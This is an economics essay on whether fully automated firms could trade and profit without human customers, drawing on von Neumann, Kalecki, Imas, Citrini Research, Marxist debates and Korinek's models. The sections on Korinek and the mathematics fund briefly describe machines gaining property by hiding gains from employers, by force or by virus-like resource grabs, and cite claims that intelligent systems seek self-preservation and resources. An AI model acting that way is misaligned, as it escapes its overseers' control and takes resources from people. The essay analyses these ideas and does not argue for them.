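In symbols, let A be the table of inputs and B the table of outputs. Let x be the list of scales at which the processes run, and p the list of prices. Two inequalities describe a steadily growing economy:

Bx ≥ αAx, and pB ≤ βpA.

The output of every good must be enough to supply the next period's inputs when everything grows by the factor α, and no process can earn more than the factor β on what it spends. If firms make more of a good than anyone needs, its price is zero, and if a process earns less than β, nobody runs it.

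These last two conditions lead to the main result. Multiplying the first inequality by the prices gives pBx = αpAx, because any good in surplus has a price of zero. Multiplying the second by the scales gives pBx = βpAx, because any process that falls short has a scale of zero. The total value of the goods is positive, so α must equal β.

If every firm reinvests all its profit in production and prices stay the same, the value and quantity of what the firms own both grow at the rate of profit. For the steel and robot companies, α and β are both about 1.225.

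The result depends heavily on full reinvestment. Suppose people own both companies and spend half the profit on steel for their own use, which comes to about 17.5% of the steel the robots bring in. The profit rate is still 22.5%, but the loop grows by only about 11.2% a period. If they spend all the profit, the loop still earns 22.5% but doesn't grow. In steady growth, the growth rate is the profit rate multiplied by the share of profit the owners reinvest.

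Von Neumann's model can also be used to choose between designs. Suppose that a heavier robot takes 10 tonnes to build but brings in 16 before it wears out. A loop of heavy robots grows by 60% a round, or about 26.5% a period, and earns the same rate of profit. To earn that rate on a light robot, the robot company would have to charge about 10.1 tonnes. The steel company would get 12 tonnes from it, a profit of less than 19%, so it would not buy one. Two companies that each sought only the highest rate of profit would therefore end up with the robot that makes the whole loop grow fastest, even if neither was trying to expand the loop. This seems to be the closest the theory comes to Land's growth for its own sake, although the growth stops when the ore runs out.

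### Paying in steel and paying in money

The two companies can trade without money because each wants what the other makes. This stops working once a third firm joins. Suppose a parts maker buys the steel, and the robot company assembles the parts into robots. The steel company wants robots, the robot company wants parts and the parts maker wants steel, so no two of them can swap goods directly.

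The robot company could get round this by accepting steel it has no use for and passing it on to the parts maker, so that steel serves as money. The three firms could also keep a shared record of who owes what and cancel debts that go round in a circle. Neither solution needs people or dollars. But all three firms must trust the record, and a firm will accept steel as payment only if it expects the next firm to accept it too.

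Doctor Mist pointed out that if both companies want cash, it is hard to see where they would get it unless they sell to somebody else. HeelBearCub, another commenter, argued that neither company can make a profit. A third, 27chaos, thought that the loop could break even at best, so both companies would do better to put their money in a bank.

Suppose steel costs $1 a tonne and a robot costs $9.80. The steel company pays $980 for 100 robots, and the robot company spends the same $980 on 980 tonnes of steel. One of them needs $980 to start, but gets it back as soon as the other spends it.

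In the next period the companies have 1,200 tonnes of steel and about 122.5 robots to sell, so at the same prices each side of the trade would come to $1,200. Unless the same dollars change hands more than once or a bank lends the companies more, prices have to fall, to about 82 cents a tonne for steel and $8 for a robot. The steel company spent $980 on robots and now sells its steel for $980. The robot company also receives exactly what it spent.

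HeelBearCub and 27chaos are therefore right about cash in this case. Each company has made no profit in dollars but a 22.5% profit in steel. A bank that paid any interest would offer a better return, because dollars also buy 22.5% more steel each period. A company whose software counts dollars should therefore sell its steel, buy no robots and keep the money, but if both companies do that, neither has a customer. A company whose software counts steel would carry on as before.

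If a bank instead increases its lending by 22.5% each period, prices stay at $1 and $9.80, and both companies earn 22.5% in dollars, less any interest they pay. Alexander's essay includes algorithm-run banks that lend to algorithm-run companies, but it doesn't mention that the lending has to keep growing. The bank's willingness to keep lending more, with only steel and robots as collateral, depends on whether firms as a whole can keep making profits in money when no person buys anything.

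## Whether profit needs human customers

A bank will keep lending to the steel company and the robot company only while it expects them to sell their products at a profit. The most common objection to Alexander's economy is that firms as a whole can't make a profit without human customers. Automated firms pay no wages, and people without wages buy nothing. The few people who own the firms already have as much as they want. So firms would cut production and stop building factories, and the economy would shrink long before a closed loop could form. This is a demand shortfall, in which firms produce less than they could because they have too few buyers.

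### Ten owners who have had enough

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas explains the objection with the example of an island, which Tom Cunningham suggested. A hundred workers use nets and ladders owned by ten other people to catch fish and pick coconuts, and they spend all their wages on the two foods. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

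When someone invents a net that catches fish by itself, the fishermen start picking coconuts instead. Fish gets cheaper, and everybody may be better off. If someone then invents a machine that picks coconuts, the workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn and spend nothing. The ten people who own the machines want only 200 items a day between them. The machines could produce 10,000 a day, so 98% of their capacity stands idle and nobody has a reason to build more.

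Martin Ford made this argument years earlier in *The Lights in the Tunnel*. In a passage that Imas quotes, Ford wrote that an economy based on mass production must eventually decline as automation spreads, because the people who rely on jobs are "the same individuals who buy the products produced". A column from Senator Sanders's office, *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, gives a popular version of much the same argument, warning that AI may bring a wide range of products that few people can afford.

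A reader pointed out under Imas's essay that the island story leaves out who makes the coconut harvesters. If a factory makes them, its purchases are also part of demand, even if the owners stop eating coconuts.

### From 100 to 52, and from 100 to 37

Imas turned the story into a small model, in which everything depends on how much of an extra dollar people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of it and owners spend 20, since the rich have already bought most of what they want. Households also do some baseline spending whatever they earn. Firms produce exactly what households buy, so

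output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − the fraction of extra income that households spend).

Before automation, workers receive 60% of all income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive 40% and spend 20 cents. Households therefore spend 62 cents of the average extra dollar (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62). Baseline spending is 38, so output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

Advanced AI then cuts labour's share from 60% to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Baseline spending rises only from 38 to 40, because people soon have enough toasters and cars. Nearly all income now goes to owners, so households spend an average of only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, which is about half its earlier level, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

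In this version, as Imas acknowledges, owners' savings are not invested. In real life owners might lend them to firms that want to build factories, so he adds investment. In his revised model, firms invest 15% of output, and their machines are worth three times their annual output. To keep output at 100 after automation, investment would have to exceed half of output, which Imas considers unrealistic without many more profitable projects. Interest rates could fall to encourage borrowing, but only so far. If they reach their floor while owners still want to save more than firms want to invest, output falls until saving and investment match. Imas estimates that output would fall to about 37, and the stock of machines would shrink roughly in proportion.

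| | Before automation | After, with no investment | After, with investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 52 | 37 |
| Wages | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 49 | 35 |

Imas reports the output figures, and the other rows follow from labour's share. Workers bear almost all the loss. Owners end up about a quarter richer without investment and about an eighth poorer with it, so the model gives little support to Ford's warning that automation would ruin the firms themselves.

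The model could easily be too optimistic about workers. In the version without investment, households spend a baseline of 40 while total wages are below 3. Either the owners do most of that spending or people without jobs pay for it from savings, which eventually run out. If the spending stopped, output would fall well below 52.

Imas still thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. That would require nearly complete automation, owners who have nothing more they want to buy, no new products worth investing in and a government that does nothing, and he doubts all four would happen at once. People have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and video games. Governments could also set up a fund that owns part of the automated economy and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does with its oil money. Imas would not let people sell their stakes, because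 anyone who did might have neither a wage nor a dividend.

These are good reasons, but they come more from history and politics than from the model. Imas argues that labour's share would have to collapse before output fell. With his figure of 40 for baseline spending, and no investment, output drops below 100 once labour's share falls below about 57%. To keep output at 100 with a labour share of 5%, baseline spending would have to nearly double, to about 76. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly people run out of wants. Imas's example of a want with a limit is artificial light, which became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much. A reader replied that each person uses about 13,000 times as much, which doesn't look like a want that people satisfied early.

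Imas also discusses *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which national income can fall because people save too little. Young people's savings from their wages pay for the machines. As software takes over their work, wages fall, people save less and the stock of machines shrinks. In one simulation national income rises by 7.8% and later falls to 4.2% below its starting point, while the stock of machines falls by 65%. With a higher saving rate, the loss becomes a lasting gain. This problem should not arise in a closed loop, because firms that reinvest their own profits don't need workers' savings to pay for new machines.

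### "Ghost GDP"

About a month after Imas's essay, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) brought a much more dramatic version to a far larger audience. Brady (2026) attributes it to James Van Geelen, the firm's founder, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They call it a scenario, not a prediction. It is written as an investment memo from June 2028. By then, American unemployment is 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their peak, and labour's share of GDP has fallen from 56% to 46% in four years.

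In Citrini Research's scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The laid-off workers buy less, so companies sell less and buy more AI to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs. One imaginary company cuts its yearly spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Output keeps rising at first, but Citrini calls much of it "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts without circulating through the economy that people live in. Machines spend nothing on luxuries. By the second quarter of 2027, output has fallen for two quarters in a row and the economy is in recession.

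Shares of the software and finance companies that the memo mentioned fell that week. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, attributed the drop more to nervous traders than to any news. He also complained that the scenario has no explicit model, so a reader can't tell why the economy crashes.

Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, disputed the idea of ghost output. Because GDP is an accounting identity, every dollar of output is a dollar of income to somebody. If a row of computers does the work of 10,000 office workers, whoever owns the computers has the money and will spend, save or invest it. Albrecht also found a contradiction in the scenario. In it, consumer spending is collapsing, but technology companies are still putting $150–200 billion a quarter into data centres, which is an enormous amount of demand.

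Two other replies rely on the same identity. *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, argues that measured output can't rise while total spending falls. A lasting slump would require wages to fall with no offsetting rise in investment, government payments or foreign demand. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) adds that prices would fall until people could afford the new goods, since otherwise the AI companies would have no revenue.

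Albrecht is right that output can't be sold without becoming somebody's income, so there is no such thing as Ghost GDP. But output equals income at any level of output. This is true of Imas's economy at 100 and also at 52, because goods that firms never produce don't count toward GDP. Lower prices are a better answer, since they make people's savings go further, but they don't help somebody with no income and no savings.

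Shearing (2026), in *On that AI “doom loop”*, came closest to Imas's view. He thought demand could fall if a few technology firms made huge profits and saved them, and that a government could respond by taxing the profits and spending the money.

The economists' replies are much less comforting about Alexander's economy than about Citrini's, because the stronger they are, the easier it is to imagine an economy that carries on without human buyers. If data centres can replace shoppers as a source of demand, there is no slump, but firms also need shoppers less. And if firms can earn their revenue from other firms' investment, AI companies don't need prices that people can afford.

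### Kalecki's identity

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki showed in the 1930s where profits come from in the economy as a whole. His result takes four lines to derive. Leave out the state and foreign trade, and count only final goods, as GDP does. Everything that firms produce then becomes either wages (W) or gross profit (P), which is profit before any allowance for machines wearing out:

output = W + P.

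Workers, owners or firms also buy everything that firms produce. Let Cw be what workers consume, Co what owners consume, and I what firms invest:

output = Cw + Co + I.

Goods that find no buyer don't spoil the sum, because accountants count them as an investment in stock. If workers spend all their wages, Cw equals W, and the two cancel when one line is set equal to the other. What remains is

P = Co + I.

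If workers spend all they earn, gross profit equals what owners consume plus what firms invest. A firm can decide to spend more but not to earn more, so Kalecki thought that this spending determines profit, rather than the reverse.

The identity refutes Ford's argument in its simple form. Suppose that firms pay wages of 50 and invest 100, and that the owners consume nothing. Output is 150 and gross profit is 100. If every firm then replaces its workers with machines, firms together lose the 50 that workers spent but save the 50 they paid in wages, so gross profit stays at 100 as long as investment does. Bakeries would close and robot makers would do well, which would be a disaster for the workers and the bakers but would not reduce total profit. If the workers had been saving some of their wages, firms would gain, because they had been paying out more in wages than they got back.

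The extreme case is an economy with no wages and no consumption. If investment is 100, gross profit is 100. If machines worth 40 wear out during the year, net profit and net investment are both 60, and the stock of machines grows by that amount.

Suppose the steel company in Alexander's example buys robots for 100, and the robot company buys steel for 45 to make them. The robot company's gross profit is 55 and the steel company's is 45, for a total of 100. The steel company's robots lose 40 in value over the year, so its net profit is 5 and the two companies' combined net profit is 60.

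The steel company has spent 100 and taken in only 45, so it needs another 55, which is what the robot company has left over. The robot company either gives the steel company credit or puts the money in a bank that lends it on. Some firm must lend like this every year, because a firm can invest more than it earns only by using the earnings of a firm that invests less.

Including the state adds another source of profit. A government that spends more than it collects in taxes raises firms' income without taking the money from their customers, which is why the taxes and public spending in Shearing's reply can work. A trade surplus has a similar effect.

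### Profit without customers needs growth

The identity shows that an economy without human customers can make a profit, but it gives no firm a reason to invest the 100 on which the profit depends.

Suppose the economy's machines are worth 400 and a tenth of their value wears out each year. A net profit of 60 is then a return of 15%, and the stock of machines also grows by 15%, so the profit rate equals the growth rate, as in von Neumann's model. If firms go on investing 100 a year, the next year starts with machines worth 460. Wear rises to 46, and net profit falls to 54. After ten years net profit is about 21, and it keeps falling towards zero as the stock approaches 1,000, where wear equals the 100 invested each year.

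To keep earning 15%, firms would have to raise investment by 15% every year. Over ten years their annual investment would grow from 100 to about 405, and all of it would go into machines whose only use is to make more machines.

If owners spend 60 a year on themselves and firms invest only the 40 needed to replace worn machines, net profit is 60 every year without any growth. A closed loop with no consumers can make a net profit only while it expands. In this limited sense, Ford was right that profit depends on consumers.

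The need for growth makes expectations important. Suppose ten companies each invest 10 a year in one another's products. If they all expect good sales, they all invest, and that investment produces the sales. If they all expect bad sales, none of them invests, and each makes a loss equal to the wear on its machines. Any one company could stop investing and save 10 without losing sales that year, because its sales depend on the other nine, whose own sales would fall slightly. In bad times this is sensible for each company, but if they all do it, sales stay low.

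Imas's owners are in this position. In the version with investment, his firms put 15% of output into machines. Their machines are worth three times output, so this is just enough to keep the stock constant. He doubts they would ever invest more than half of output, because no one would buy the extra goods. Albrecht replies that savings finance investment. They can, but the robot company may prefer to keep its 55 rather than lend it, and then the steel company buys fewer robots and both companies earn less.

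Full automation also gives firms a better reason to invest than they have today. A new machine now usually needs a worker, so a country that builds machines faster than it finds workers gets less and less from each one it adds. Robots that build and operate other robots remove that limit, and the steel and robot companies could go on earning a 22.5% return in steel until the ore ran out. Returns that high would attract investment without very low interest rates. Full automation might provide the many profitable projects that Imas thought unrealistic, although most of them would involve selling to other firms that were expanding for the same reason.

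A firm is also less likely than a person to stop seeking more because it has enough. An owner who has all the coconuts he can eat may still want to own more harvesters than his neighbour. A program told to make money has no appetite to satisfy and would stop investing only if it expected a loss.

### Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg

Marxist economists argued more than a century ago about whether profit needs human customers. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, claimed from 1894 onwards that production creates its own market. He changed the figures in a table Karl Marx had used to work out how an economy could expand year after year. He concluded that as long as firms expanded in the right proportions, they could sell everything they made even if people consumed less each year, because every new product also represented the power to buy another.

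*Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (Bukharin, 1925) quotes a passage in which Tugan-Baranovsky imagined that machines had replaced every worker but one, who kept the "colossus of machines" running. If the owners wanted to save instead of consuming, firms could use coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals ran out. He admitted that this might sound like utter nonsense but insisted that it was true. His example closely resembles Alexander's steel company and robot company, described about 120 years later, except that one worker remains.

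Rosa Luxemburg argued in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) that he had mistaken arithmetic for evidence. His sums would go on working for as long as the ink and paper lasted, she wrote, but he had never asked whether real firms behave as the table requires. She also asked for whose sake production was growing. The coal industry expands so that the iron industry can expand, so that the machine industry can expand, so that more consumer goods can feed and clothe a growing number of coal, iron and machine workers. "We are running in circles," she complained. She thought a capitalist who built machines only to build more machines would be producing "to no purpose whatever".

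The circle of production that Rosa Luxemburg described still involved people, since it included making the workers' food and clothes. She thought even the workers' spending wasn't enough to keep the economy growing. In Bukharin's account, she held that a purely capitalist society could never sell all that it produced beyond its own needs.

Bukharin disagreed with both. He thought capitalism could expand without outside buyers, as Marx had said, though with violent crises. But he also thought making machines always leads eventually to making things for people. If coal and iron served only to make more coal and iron, he wrote, one might as well order the last worker to spit at the ceiling all day. A new machine factory can make more looms, and the looms make far more linen, which somebody has to buy. Machines also need fuel and oil, and more fuel means more miners, who need food.

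Tugan-Baranovsky was right that firms can, in principle, sell everything to one another while consumption falls. Kalecki's identity allows it, and the example with 12 tonnes of output from 8 tonnes of input shows that it can be physically possible too. Luxemburg's question about purpose and Bukharin's joke about the ceiling are reasons to call such an economy pointless or worthless, but not to think it impossible. Bukharin's point about miners was a good one in 1925, but it fails if machines do the mining.

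Luxemburg's objection to the arithmetic still holds, because a balanced table shows what would happen if firms invested in the right proportions but not why they would. Tugan-Baranovsky conceded that getting the proportions wrong causes crises, and his clearest statement of the theory assumed a planned economy whose managers knew all the demand and could move workers and machines freely. Private firms have a much harder job because they have to guess one another's plans. Automated firms that share data might do better, but they might also all make the same wrong guess.

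### How much demand comes from investment now

Households consume about two-thirds of American GDP, and around a fifth is investment. In China, consumption and investment are each roughly 40%. Investment there reached a little under half of GDP around 2011, about as high as it has been in any large economy.

If American households halved their spending, that would leave a gap of about a third of GDP. To fill it, investment would have to rise from about a fifth of GDP to more than half, which is close to the share that Imas thought unrealistic. China's record suggests that a big economy can run for decades with investment at twice the American share, but not that it can do so without consumers, because much of China's investment served human customers. It went into flats, which count as investment although people live in them, and into factories that sell to people abroad. When Chinese households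 stopped buying so many flats after 2021, property investment fell sharply.

AI investment is the best current example of firms buying from other firms on a large scale. Flight put AI capital spending at $650 billion in February 2026, about 2% of American GDP. A few months later, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the combined plans of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for the year at about $725 billion, up 77%. But AI spending would have to be about seventeen times Flight's figure to replace half of household consumption. Part of the money goes abroad, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

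AI spending already props up demand to some extent. In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, described the rest of the American economy as potentially weak. He thought that without AI spending, unemployment would probably face noticeable upward pressure, though a recession would not necessarily follow. According to Bivens, companies add to demand by buying buildings and equipment, and rising share prices add to it by making shareholders feel rich enough to spend more; the second effect depends entirely on human customers.

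Some of the suppliers in this boom also finance their own buyers. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. In October its rival AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of chips and gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as the deal met certain targets.

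Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports sales of $10 billion and a gross profit of $7 billion, but its cash has fallen by the $3 billion it spent making the chips. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares, so its profit depends on what the shares are worth.

This is the same arrangement as the robot company's loan of 55 to the steel company, and it isn't a trick in itself. Any group of firms that depends on investment has to pass the savings of some members to others, and a supplier with spare cash is an obvious lender. But such lending can also hide weak demand, because the supplier records sales whether or not the AI company will ever earn enough to justify the chips. Bivens called such financing potentially fragile but did not expect it to cause a financial crisis,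 at least not yet.

These deals still depend largely on human customers. Nvidia and AMD profit from OpenAI's shares or its orders only if OpenAI can eventually cover its costs, and it sells its services to people and to companies that mostly serve people. In a closed loop, the AI company would have to earn that money from other automated firms that wanted its output for their own expansion. Anton Korinek has described an economy of this kind, in which the machines' upkeep and multiplication take the place of human consumption.

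## Whether machines can be customers in their own right

Kalecki's identity explains how firms could earn profits by selling only to one another, but it treats spending on a robot, a yacht and a loaf of bread the same way. People who insist that only humans can be customers may mean that only humans can pay, want things, or benefit from a purchase. These are three different claims, because paying, wanting and benefiting can be separate even within a family. In Alexander's battery example, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. If the child hates soccer but needs the exercise, he benefits from a ride he neither wants nor pays for.

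### Uneasy people and programs with goals

Rick Hull, a Slate Star Codex commenter, thought Alexander had ignored the foundation of economics. Hull relied on the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who held that economic activity comes from beings who act to make themselves more comfortable. "Can an AI even be uncomfortable?" Hull asked. If not, he couldn't see what would motivate it.

Mises's definition of action in *Acting Man*, a Mises Daily excerpt from his book *Human Action*, supports Hull. Mises defined action as conscious, purposeful behaviour, as opposed to reflexes. A person acts only if he feels uneasiness, imagines a better state of affairs and expects that doing something will bring it closer.

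Alexander replied that the definition might not apply to nonhumans. He asked whether Hull would call it economic activity if tiny robots ate the world to copy themselves. Another commenter on Slate Star Codex said that the definition of economics was worth debating, but that the debate didn't count against a prediction of what an AI might do. This seems right, because trade between a steel company and a robot company would destroy the same land whatever economists called it.

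Other commenters thought that having a goal was enough. The commenter blacktrance gave the example of a chess program, which aims to win, predicts what will happen and moves pieces accordingly. A program could pursue some other goal by buying and selling. Jon Gunnarsson argued that Mises wrote about people only because he had people in mind, and that his theory applies equally to animals, space aliens and AIs. He thought the theory doesn't depend on whether an AI feels uneasy, just as it doesn't depend on how mind and body are related.

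Gunnarsson overstated this a little. Mises wrote that the incentive to act is always some uneasiness, and he declined to discuss nonhuman actors because beings who think and act differently were "beyond the reach of the human mind". But his theory of prices assumes much less about the actor than his definition of action does. A later chapter, *The Scope and Method of Catallactics* (catallactics is the study of market exchange), argues that a seller who takes the higher of two prices, other things being equal, needs no special motive. A steel company that will pay eleven tonnes for a robot but not thirteen behaves as this theory predicts.

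Mises also used the term "quasi-action" for the behaviour of animals that act as if they had purposes, although he found no trace of a conscious mind behind it. He thought nobody could make sense of this behaviour without the ideas of purpose and success. A mining company run by software would fit this description fairly well.

Hull could have found a better objection in the same later chapter. Mises wrote that a businessman is "a servant of the consumers", whose whims are law to him as long as they pay, but that he is free to do what he likes when he spends his own income. On this view, the steel company and the robot company are both servants with no consumer to serve. Giving a company the goal of making money doesn't turn it into a consumer, because making money is what servants of the consumers do. For machines to be customers in their own right, some of them would have to spend as consumers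 do.

### Food and electricity

The economist Anton Korinek built a model in which machines can be customers. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he complained that a "human-centric mindset" hides what is going on in AI. Economists normally describe people as agents who consume and machines as objects that absorb investment. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) describes both as absorbing resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and as supplying work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, but he thought the economic function was the same.

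Each population follows a stated rule of growth. If there are N people or machines, and each absorbs an amount x, the number in the next period is

N′ = G(x) × N.

The subsistence level is the amount at which the growth function G equals one and the population stays constant. For people this is roughly enough food and shelter to replace each generation, and for machines it is enough for upkeep and replacement.

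The two populations share one economy. In Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, the market-clearing condition is

Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T).

Xʰ and Xᵐ are the total amounts that people and machines absorb, and Y is output. Lʰ and Lᵐ are the work they supply, and Aʰ and Aᵐ are how productive that work is. T stands for anything in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The condition requires people and machines together to absorb everything the economy makes.

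The model becomes much clearer with numbers. Suppose that every person and every machine needs one unit of output per period, and that a machine does the work of six people. Korinek's simplest example, in which human and machine work are interchangeable, can then take the form

output = √(100 × (people + 6 × machines)),

where 100 is the quantity of land. With no machines, the land supports 100 people, who produce 100 units and absorb all of them. With 120 machines, it supports 180 people. One more machine would then add exactly the one unit that it uses up, so any further machines leave less for people.

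| People | Machines | Output | Share of the land that people must own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 120 | 300 | 100% |
| 160 | 240 | 400 | 70% |
| 100 | 400 | 500 | 36% |
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 0% |

Korinek calls the full set of such steady combinations the absorption frontier. If a machine did the work of only one person, the frontier would be a straight line on which every machine displaced one person. Once machines are productive enough, which in this example means that each does the work of more than two people, the frontier bulges outwards, and people are better off with some machines than with none.

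### Who owns the land

The last column of the table is the most important. In a competitive market, each worker, human or machine, earns what one more of its kind would add to output. With 180 people and 120 machines, a machine earns 1 and a person earns a sixth. People's wages total 30, but people can absorb 180 because they own all the land, which brings in the other 150. Korinek treats people as a single group, so the model doesn't cover what happens to a person who owns no land and earns a sixth of what he needs.

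He describes this first row in two ways. Either people own everything, including the machines, or the machines are free but own only their own work, which he calls "emancipated but broke". The numbers are the same either way, which is a weakness if the aim is to find out whether machines can be customers.

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, used horses as his first example of another entity that shares an economy with people. A horse absorbs oats, supplies work and multiplies, so it meets every condition in the model. But the farmer pays for the oats and can stop paying, as farmers did when they bought tractors, so a horse is hardly a customer of the oat merchant. To be a buyer, an entity must absorb resources and also have its own means of paying for them.

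In the lower rows of the table, the machines must own part of the land. Korinek lists several ways they might get it. People could give them property at the start, or machines could accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient. Sufficiently intelligent machines might keep some of the gains from their work, much as an employee can when her employer cannot check on her. They could also use force or take resources as computer viruses do. He adds that none of this requires consciousness or a soul.

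He also works out that if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and population fall towards zero, because machines compete for the same land and energy. There are three exceptions. People might keep all the property, which is a legal and political choice. The machines might have no use for the resources that go into goods people consume. Or they might need something that only human labour can help to make, which is the trade leverage that Critch and Krueger worried about losing.

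### The "fallacy" that demand needs humans

The last row has 600 machines and no people, and the machines absorb the 600 units they make. Korinek called this a "well-functioning economy where machines produce solely for machines", and described the idea that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods" as a fallacy. Demand in the model is whatever people and machines absorb, so machines alone can absorb everything if their work and land give them enough to sustain themselves.

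Korinek is right about the word "necessary", but the market-clearing condition in his model assumes that everything the economy makes finds a taker. Imas's island, where the machines stand mostly idle because their owners have eaten enough, therefore can't occur in the model. Korinek shows that demand could come from machines, but he doesn't show that this demand would be sufficient.

A profit-seeking firm also wouldn't keep 600 machines. Each one costs 1 to maintain, but an extra machine adds only half a unit to output, and the machines cover the other half with income from their land. A landowner who wanted profit would cut the number to 150, where one more machine adds exactly what it costs. Output would then be 300 and upkeep 150, leaving a surplus of 150. The firms would face the problem Ford described, with nobody to sell this surplus to, because there are no people to consume it and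 it isn't worth investing in more machines.

Korinek's machine-only economy avoids this because its machines spend their income on their own survival and multiplication, whether or not doing so is profitable. Mises argued that when a businessman gives a needy friend a job at more than the friend's work is worth, the extra salary is consumption, although it appears in the accounts as a business cost. The half unit that each of the 600 machines spends on itself beyond what it adds is consumption in the same sense.

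Machines like these would therefore be customers in their own right, because they would have land to pay from and would use the goods instead of reselling them. Alexander's two companies, by contrast, buy only to sell and would have no reason to keep an unprofitable robot.

Korinek thinks the early stages of a machine economy may already be visible. He divided American spending in the second quarter of 2018 into $13.9 trillion of human absorption (consumption), $3.6 trillion of machine absorption (investment) and $3.5 trillion of government spending, which he counted as shared. The total exceeds the GDP of $20.4 trillion because the country imported more than it exported. He considered the machine figure a severe underestimate, since companies record most of what their AI systems use as a running cost rather than as investment.

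The figure is too high in another respect, because it includes houses built for people. He also counts technology firms such as Google and Facebook as early artificial agents. These firms accumulate wealth, give their shareholders little control and spent about $20 billion on server farms in 2018. But companies buy servers to sell things, and they stop paying for servers that are no longer profitable. By that test, the servers are more like the farmer's horses than the 600 machines.

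### A fund that wants mathematics

Alexander's essay contains a better example of a machine that consumes. A rich philanthropist sets up an automated charity with a fixed preference for mathematical research and leaves it to run by itself. The charity pays for proofs because it wants them, not to make money, so it is a final customer. A strict follower of Mises could answer that the want still belongs to the philanthropist, as it would if she had left instructions in a will.

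Alexander didn't think such organisations would take over. If 99.9% of the basic preferences in the economy were human and 0.1% were for mathematics, then mathematics would get about 0.1% of the attention, because a nonhuman buyer's influence is limited by its share of the money. The rest of the economy would go on serving people "unless something went wrong".

Saving could cause a problem. Suppose that all wealth earns 5% a year and that people spend two fifths of this income, so their wealth grows by 3% a year. If the fund also spends two fifths, its share of all wealth will stay at 0.1%. If it reinvests everything, it will still own less than 1% after a century, but about half of all wealth after 360 years.

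In those 360 years it would have paid for no mathematics. A fund meant to produce as many proofs as possible, no matter when, might always do better by waiting another year. Korinek lists this kind of patience as a way for machines to gain property. He also cites a claim by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a sufficiently intelligent system will pursue self-preservation and more resources whatever its final goal is. If they are right, a rich fund for mathematics could look for a long time like a company whose only goal is growth. A founder could prevent this fairly easily by requiring the fund to spend a fixed part of its wealth every year, as long as the requirement held.

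A machine's preferences needn't make sense to anyone else. A Slate Star Codex commenter called hypnosifl pointed out that people could program machines to want random strings of ones and zeros, and wondered if a whole economy might consist of making and trading them. Hypnosifl thought this almost reduced Alexander's idea to absurdity. Aegeus replied that nearly all consumer goods are useless for survival, and that an economy only needs somebody who wants a thing and will trade for it. The steel company would refuse the strings, though, because it can't mine with them. Like a stamp collector, a machine that collected random strings would therefore need to offer steel, land or money in return.

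### "Utterly pointless"

If a machine can have an income and a goal, it can be a buyer. Alexander's complaint that an ascended economy would be "utterly pointless" is about whether anyone benefits. The commenter Graeme doubted that a brilliant AI would settle on endless production for its own sake, and asked if it would have "NO better ideas of what to do with all of that power". JBeshir answered that intelligence doesn't supply better ideas by itself, because an AI steers towards whatever goal it has and things have worth only to somebody who values them.

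JBeshir explains why the steel company wouldn't get bored, but that doesn't make its expansion good. Anyone who judges the expansion pointless is using human standards, and people have reason to use those standards when they decide whether to build such a company.

Having human customers at the end of the chain doesn't guarantee a sensible economy either. Alexander imagined automated industry spreading across the galaxy while the population stayed at a few billion, until companies were fetching glacier water from Pluto for rich people who couldn't think of anything better to buy. He called this wasteful. Blacktrance disagreed because people would be spending their own wealth on what they wanted. TheAncientGeek replied that if the least wasteful economy is the one that does people the most good, letting a few very rich people spend as they like is unlikely to produce it.

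Hanson's reply to Alexander is also about benefit, but he was defending a different economy, one of emulated minds. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, he objected to Alexander's view that emulated minds who think only about their work would be hardly better than no minds at all. He wrote that most of the people we admire are workaholics. He thought Alexander valued leisure too highly to see any worth in people devoted to work, and found this ironic because Alexander had a full-time job as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays in his spare time.

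Hanson also doubted that employers would want the drugged and edited workers Alexander described. Breaks make people more productive even when they are already motivated. A wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form useful relationships. He expected employers to adapt these features of the human mind, at least early on, because evolution had kept them for good reasons.

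A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that researchers would have a strong incentive to keep reducing the computing power a worker needs. A company could copy one slightly improved worker across a whole industry, so even a version that did the same work with 10% less computing power would be worth a great deal to whoever made it. Hanson had already written that he wasn't offering any long-term assurances, and over a long period the commenter's argument seems stronger than his.

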